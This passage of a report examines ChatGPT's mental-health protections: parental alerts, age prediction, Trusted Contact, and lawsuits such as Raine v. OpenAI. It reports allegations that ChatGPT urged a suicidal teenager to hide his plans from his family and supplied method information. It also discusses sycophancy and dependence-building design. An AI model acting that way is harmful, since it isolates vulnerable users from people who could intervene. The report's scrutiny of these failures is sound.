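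The council advises OpenAI, asks questions and helps define healthy use of AI. It has no power to make decisions for the company, which wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". Individual members helped the company choose which parental controls to build first and influenced the tone of its alerts to parents.

Their advice had less influence on whether OpenAI launched a product. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan to allow erotic conversations, partly because of the risk of emotional dependence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had already told members it intended to go ahead. It shelved the plan two months later, after staff and investors also objected, so the council may have helped to stop the feature but could not have done so alone.

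### Parental controls and alerts

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. Either a parent or a teenager aged 13 or over can invite the other to link accounts, and the other must accept. Either can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent's settings no longer apply, but ChatGPT notifies the parent.

The parent never sees the teenager's conversations. The table gives the main settings available in late 2026, as listed in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

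| Setting | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Limits graphic material, viral challenges, romantic or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use what it remembers about the teenager | On in most regions |
| Voice Mode | Allows spoken conversation | On |
| Image generation | Allows the teenager to create and edit images | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models | On |
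| Health | Allows connections to health data | On where available |
| Study mode | Starts new chats with guided learning | Off |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT at set times | Off |

The default settings do little to discourage attachment. Memory and voice, which can make ChatGPT feel more like a companion, are on until a parent turns them off. Quiet hours are the only setting that limits time, and a parent has to schedule them. The content filter and the alerts are on by default once a parent links an account.

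Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews each case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. At launch, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) admitted that some alarms would be false but argued that this was better than staying silent. OpenAI was also still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

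OpenAI has since added alerts for possible eating disorders, which trained reviewers also check, and for accounts it closes over violence. An alert names the general concern but includes none of the conversation. Parents cannot take the absence of an alert as a sign that their child is fine. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. No alert covers emotional reliance, so a parent may be told about a suicidal conversation but not that their child confides only in ChatGPT.

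### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

Parental controls cannot help teenagers whose parents never link an account. For these teenagers, OpenAI relies on age prediction, which began on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active and how their use changes. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics they discuss. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the teenage settings.

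An age-prediction system can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. At one stage OpenAI's system took about 12% of minors for adults, according to the Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, which would mean some 12 million teenagers with adult settings. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults had been placed in the teenage version.

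Adults can correct the mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Some users resent handing over personal data because software misjudged their age. This error is easier to fix than the reverse, because an adult who loses features has a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old with adult settings has little reason to. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that test accounts registered to adults stayed on adult settings even after the user claimed to be 13.

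Since 18 August 2026, users whom OpenAI identifies as teenagers get ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools within the ordinary product. It includes break reminders and regular cues that ChatGPT is an AI. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These accounts also have no ads, which removes one commercial reason to prolong teenagers' conversations.

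### Trusted Contact for adults

Adults had no equivalent of the parental alert until 7 May 2026, when OpenAI began to introduce Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers, who aim to examine the case within an hour, then decide whether to send the contact a brief message. Like parents, the contact sees none of the conversation. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

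The feature respects adults' choices better than safety routing does, because it does nothing unless they set it up. It also directs them towards another person. But users have to think of it before a crisis, and they need someone to nominate. Turley argued against refusing personal topics because some users have no one else to talk to, and those users are the least likely to have someone to nominate.

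## Whether the protections are adequate

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a California student who died by suicide that April at 16. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, contains most of the arguments that critics have since made about ChatGPT's protections. OpenAI introduced safety routing, parental controls and age prediction only after the parents sued.

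### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed in San Francisco, describes how Adam's use of ChatGPT changed over about seven months. He began in September 2024 with geometry, chemistry and Spanish homework. By late autumn he was telling the chatbot about his anxiety. The parents allege that it became his closest confidant and later gave him information about methods of suicide. When he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him, they allege, ChatGPT urged him to keep his plans hidden. "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you", it wrote.

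The parents argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to behave like this. They point to its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner, its sycophancy and the way it kept conversations going. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline and never stopped it. They say his chats rose from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that OpenAI already had software that blocked requests for copyrighted material, and that the parents say the company could have used the same technology to stop dangerous conversations.

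No verdict on these allegations had become public by early December 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested calling a crisis hotline, but also discouraged Adam from telling his family about his intentions.

One of OpenAI's defences is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but someone suing over a service usually has to prove negligence. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the Raines would probably lose their two strict product liability claims but could still argue that the company was negligent. The defence does not address whether ChatGPT treated Adam safely.

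After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of earlier messages may influence it more than its safety training does. This weakness is serious because it affects the people who talk to ChatGPT most. It also means a model can do well in short tests and still fail someone who has confided in it for months.

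### The later lawsuits

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). The first wrongful death claims concerned people who died between the ages of 16 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so measures for teenagers alone could not have covered them all.

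A San Francisco judge coordinated the California cases in January 2026, which lets one court handle their shared evidence and legal questions. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December he had 33 cases before him, including Raine. In a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, a judge refused in April to dismiss the suit or put it on hold, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

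One of the newer coordinated cases tests the protections OpenAI added after Raine. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that Mathias told ChatGPT in late March that he was thinking of suicide, and that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems. By then OpenAI had updated its models' handling of distress, begun predicting users' ages and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the allegations are accurate, the danger did not end with GPT-4o's removal. However, the published account of these conversations comes from the family and its lawyers, and a few alarming replies can look different in a full transcript.

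State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependency. Texas sued that month too, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November, also over deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A state that sues over deception generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is likely to be the hardest part of the families' cases.

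Turley is not a defendant in Raine. Altman is the only person the parents sue by name, though they also sue up to ten unidentified employees who they allege helped rush GPT-4o's release in May 2024. No other suit appears to name him, and there is no public sign that he has testified in any suit.

### The scale of harm

Lawsuits show what may have happened to individuals but not how common it is. The same is true of the New York Times investigation, in which Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters can find only the cases that someone tells them about, so the true number is probably higher, but their count doesn't show by how much.

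OpenAI can look at users' conversations directly. In October 2025 it published estimates, based on a sample of them, of the share of users who show certain signs in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then and the 1.2 billion it has now. The last column, which uses the current figure, assumes that the rates have not changed.

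| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The two 0.15% figures match by coincidence. They describe different signs, and the rows cannot be added together because one person can show several. The figures also do not count people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many users with signs of psychosis or suicidal intent would have been ill without it, and talking to it may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to know how similar people fared without the chatbot.

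A weekly figure also leaves the yearly total very uncertain. The total could range from 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. Neither extreme is plausible, but the total depends heavily on whether these episodes are brief or long, and OpenAI's estimate does not distinguish between them.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman wrote on X that serious problems could arise for the tiny share of users who are in a fragile state of mind. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population.

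The clinicians' figure is about 70 to 210 times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. But OpenAI estimated how many people showed possible signs of an episode in one week, while the clinicians were describing a susceptibility, which a person can have for life without ever having an episode. If ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, 40 million to 120 million of the 800 million would have been susceptible. Even if everyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania were susceptible, they would have made up at most about one in 70 of the susceptible users.

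Both figures can therefore be right. The clinicians' figure is more useful for deciding how carefully to test a model before release, because it indicates how many people a sycophantic update could affect. OpenAI's figure is closer to a measure of how many people are in trouble at a given time.

### Whether the safeguards work

The best independent evidence in OpenAI's favor is an October 2025 comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. She said it also tailored its advice to the user's particular condition, for example an eating disorder or depression, instead of just referring everyone to a hotline. She called these answers "truly beautifully done".

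The one major fault Vasan found was that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI had admitted a similar weakness after the Raines sued. The company's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that it had "made meaningful improvements on the reliability of our safeguards in long conversations". The article gives neither the number of conversations that the psychiatrists tested nor their scores, so it supports the claim that GPT-5 was better but does not show by how much.

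The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI to study emotional use also tested the new model, in conversations that imitated mental health crises. It found a significant improvement over GPT-4o, but the model still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the August version of GPT-5 had done poorly on emotional reliance and the October version almost perfectly. The newspaper did not specify which version the lab tested. The lab's finding agrees with OpenAI's if it was the August version, but OpenAI's score looks too generous if it was the October version.

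Independent evidence from 2026 is more limited, and the clearest concerns teenagers' accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested parental alerts and found that the system can miss conversations a parent would want to know about, but it tested too few accounts to show how often this happens. The most detailed figures on long conversations are OpenAI's own, from tests of its safety summaries that did not cover emotional reliance. Outside researchers could fill this gap by simulating weeks of increasingly dependent conversation on adult and teenage accounts, then reporting how often ChatGPT responded badly and how long it took to change course.

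Some clinicians object that good replies are the wrong measure of success. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said that a person who intends to die needs to reach someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care, and that chatbots do not make that connection. OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that ChatGPT refuses requests for harmful information, encourages people to contact someone they trust or a professional, and refers them to local crisis lines. It is also trained to recognise indirect signs that build up over time.

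Raila described what ChatGPT does, while Wilcox was concerned with what happens to the person next. The case NPR investigated shows why both matter. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry. Her parents have shared the conversation, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT did recommend the American crisis line, 988, so some of its replies would have passed a test that checks only for a referral, but it is unclear whether she contacted the line.

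OpenAI has since moved some way towards Wilcox's position. It can alert a parent or trusted contact when a user is in crisis, but that person is usually a relative or friend without training. OpenAI's published results cover how its models answer and do not show how many people at risk go on to get help.

### Whether ChatGPT should offer emotional support at all

A more basic objection is that OpenAI should not have allowed this use, since its staff had seen the danger years earlier. Gretchen Krueger, the former policy researcher who said some of the harm "was foreseen", had tested OpenAI's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. This was around 2020, when employees were arguing about Replika, the companion app that used one of OpenAI's models.

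Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told the Times that many users fell in love with their companions. How much they depended on them began to show when Replika started charging for erotic messages. OpenAI could have learned from this that a company may not see how attached people are to a chatbot until it restricts their access. Five years later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning and was surprised by the response.

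There were other warnings. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. OpenAI responded to some of these signs. It parted with Replika, and it began research with MIT because of the voice mode. Foreseeing a general risk is also different from knowing that a particular release will hurt someone. But the lack of a sycophancy test before the April 2025 update is hard to excuse, because Anthropic had shown three years earlier that such a test was possible.

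The Raines' complaint goes further by challenging the policy that Turley defended when he called refusing personal topics "the easy way out". According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The new instructions also barred the model from encouraging self-harm. The parents call these instructions contradictory and allege that OpenAI adopted them to keep people engaged.

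A more charitable explanation is that someone who reveals suicidal thoughts and gets a flat refusal may feel rejected and tell nobody else. Listening is often the right response for a person, but a person can also stay nearby, call a doctor or tell the family. ChatGPT could do none of these things for Adam Raine. Under the policy Raila described to NPR, ChatGPT keeps talking but withholds harmful information and directs people to outside help. This is a reasonable compromise, but it is much harder to carry out reliably than a refusal, particularly in the long conversations where OpenAI's safeguards have been weakest.

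Some of Krueger's colleagues took the opposite view in the Replika dispute and argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said people who feel they are a burden to others are drawn to something free, non-judgemental and available at any hour. She thinks chatbots can help some people who are struggling, but she has also seen their safeguards fail.

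However, popularity is weak evidence of benefit. Vasan's praise for GPT-5 is better evidence, but it is about the quality of the advice, not whether anyone recovered. The OpenAI–MIT trial found that participants became slightly less lonely over a month, but it had no comparison group without a chatbot. The case for ChatGPT as emotional support still depends largely on users' own accounts and on the argument that some of them have no alternative.

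Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist, attentive parents and a close friend, but none of them knew how ill she was. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that ChatGPT kept her from opening up to them. No one can know whether Sophie would have done so without it, since people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. But her case shows a gap in Turley's argument, which is about people who have no one to talk to. ChatGPT offers the same support to people who do, and for them it may replace a conversation with someone who could intervene. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, and she is campaigning for the industry to change.

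The argument from adult choice does not apply to Adam Raine or Mathias Habib, who were minors. Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, accepts that AI will help cure diseases and make people more productive, but says that none of this happens in a chat with a 15-year-old. "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" he asked in a statement that Tech Justice Law published. OpenAI has responded by keeping teenagers on ChatGPT with stricter settings. Banning them would avoid reliance on those settings, but a ban would depend on the same imperfect age prediction, and the teenagers it missed would be using the adult version.
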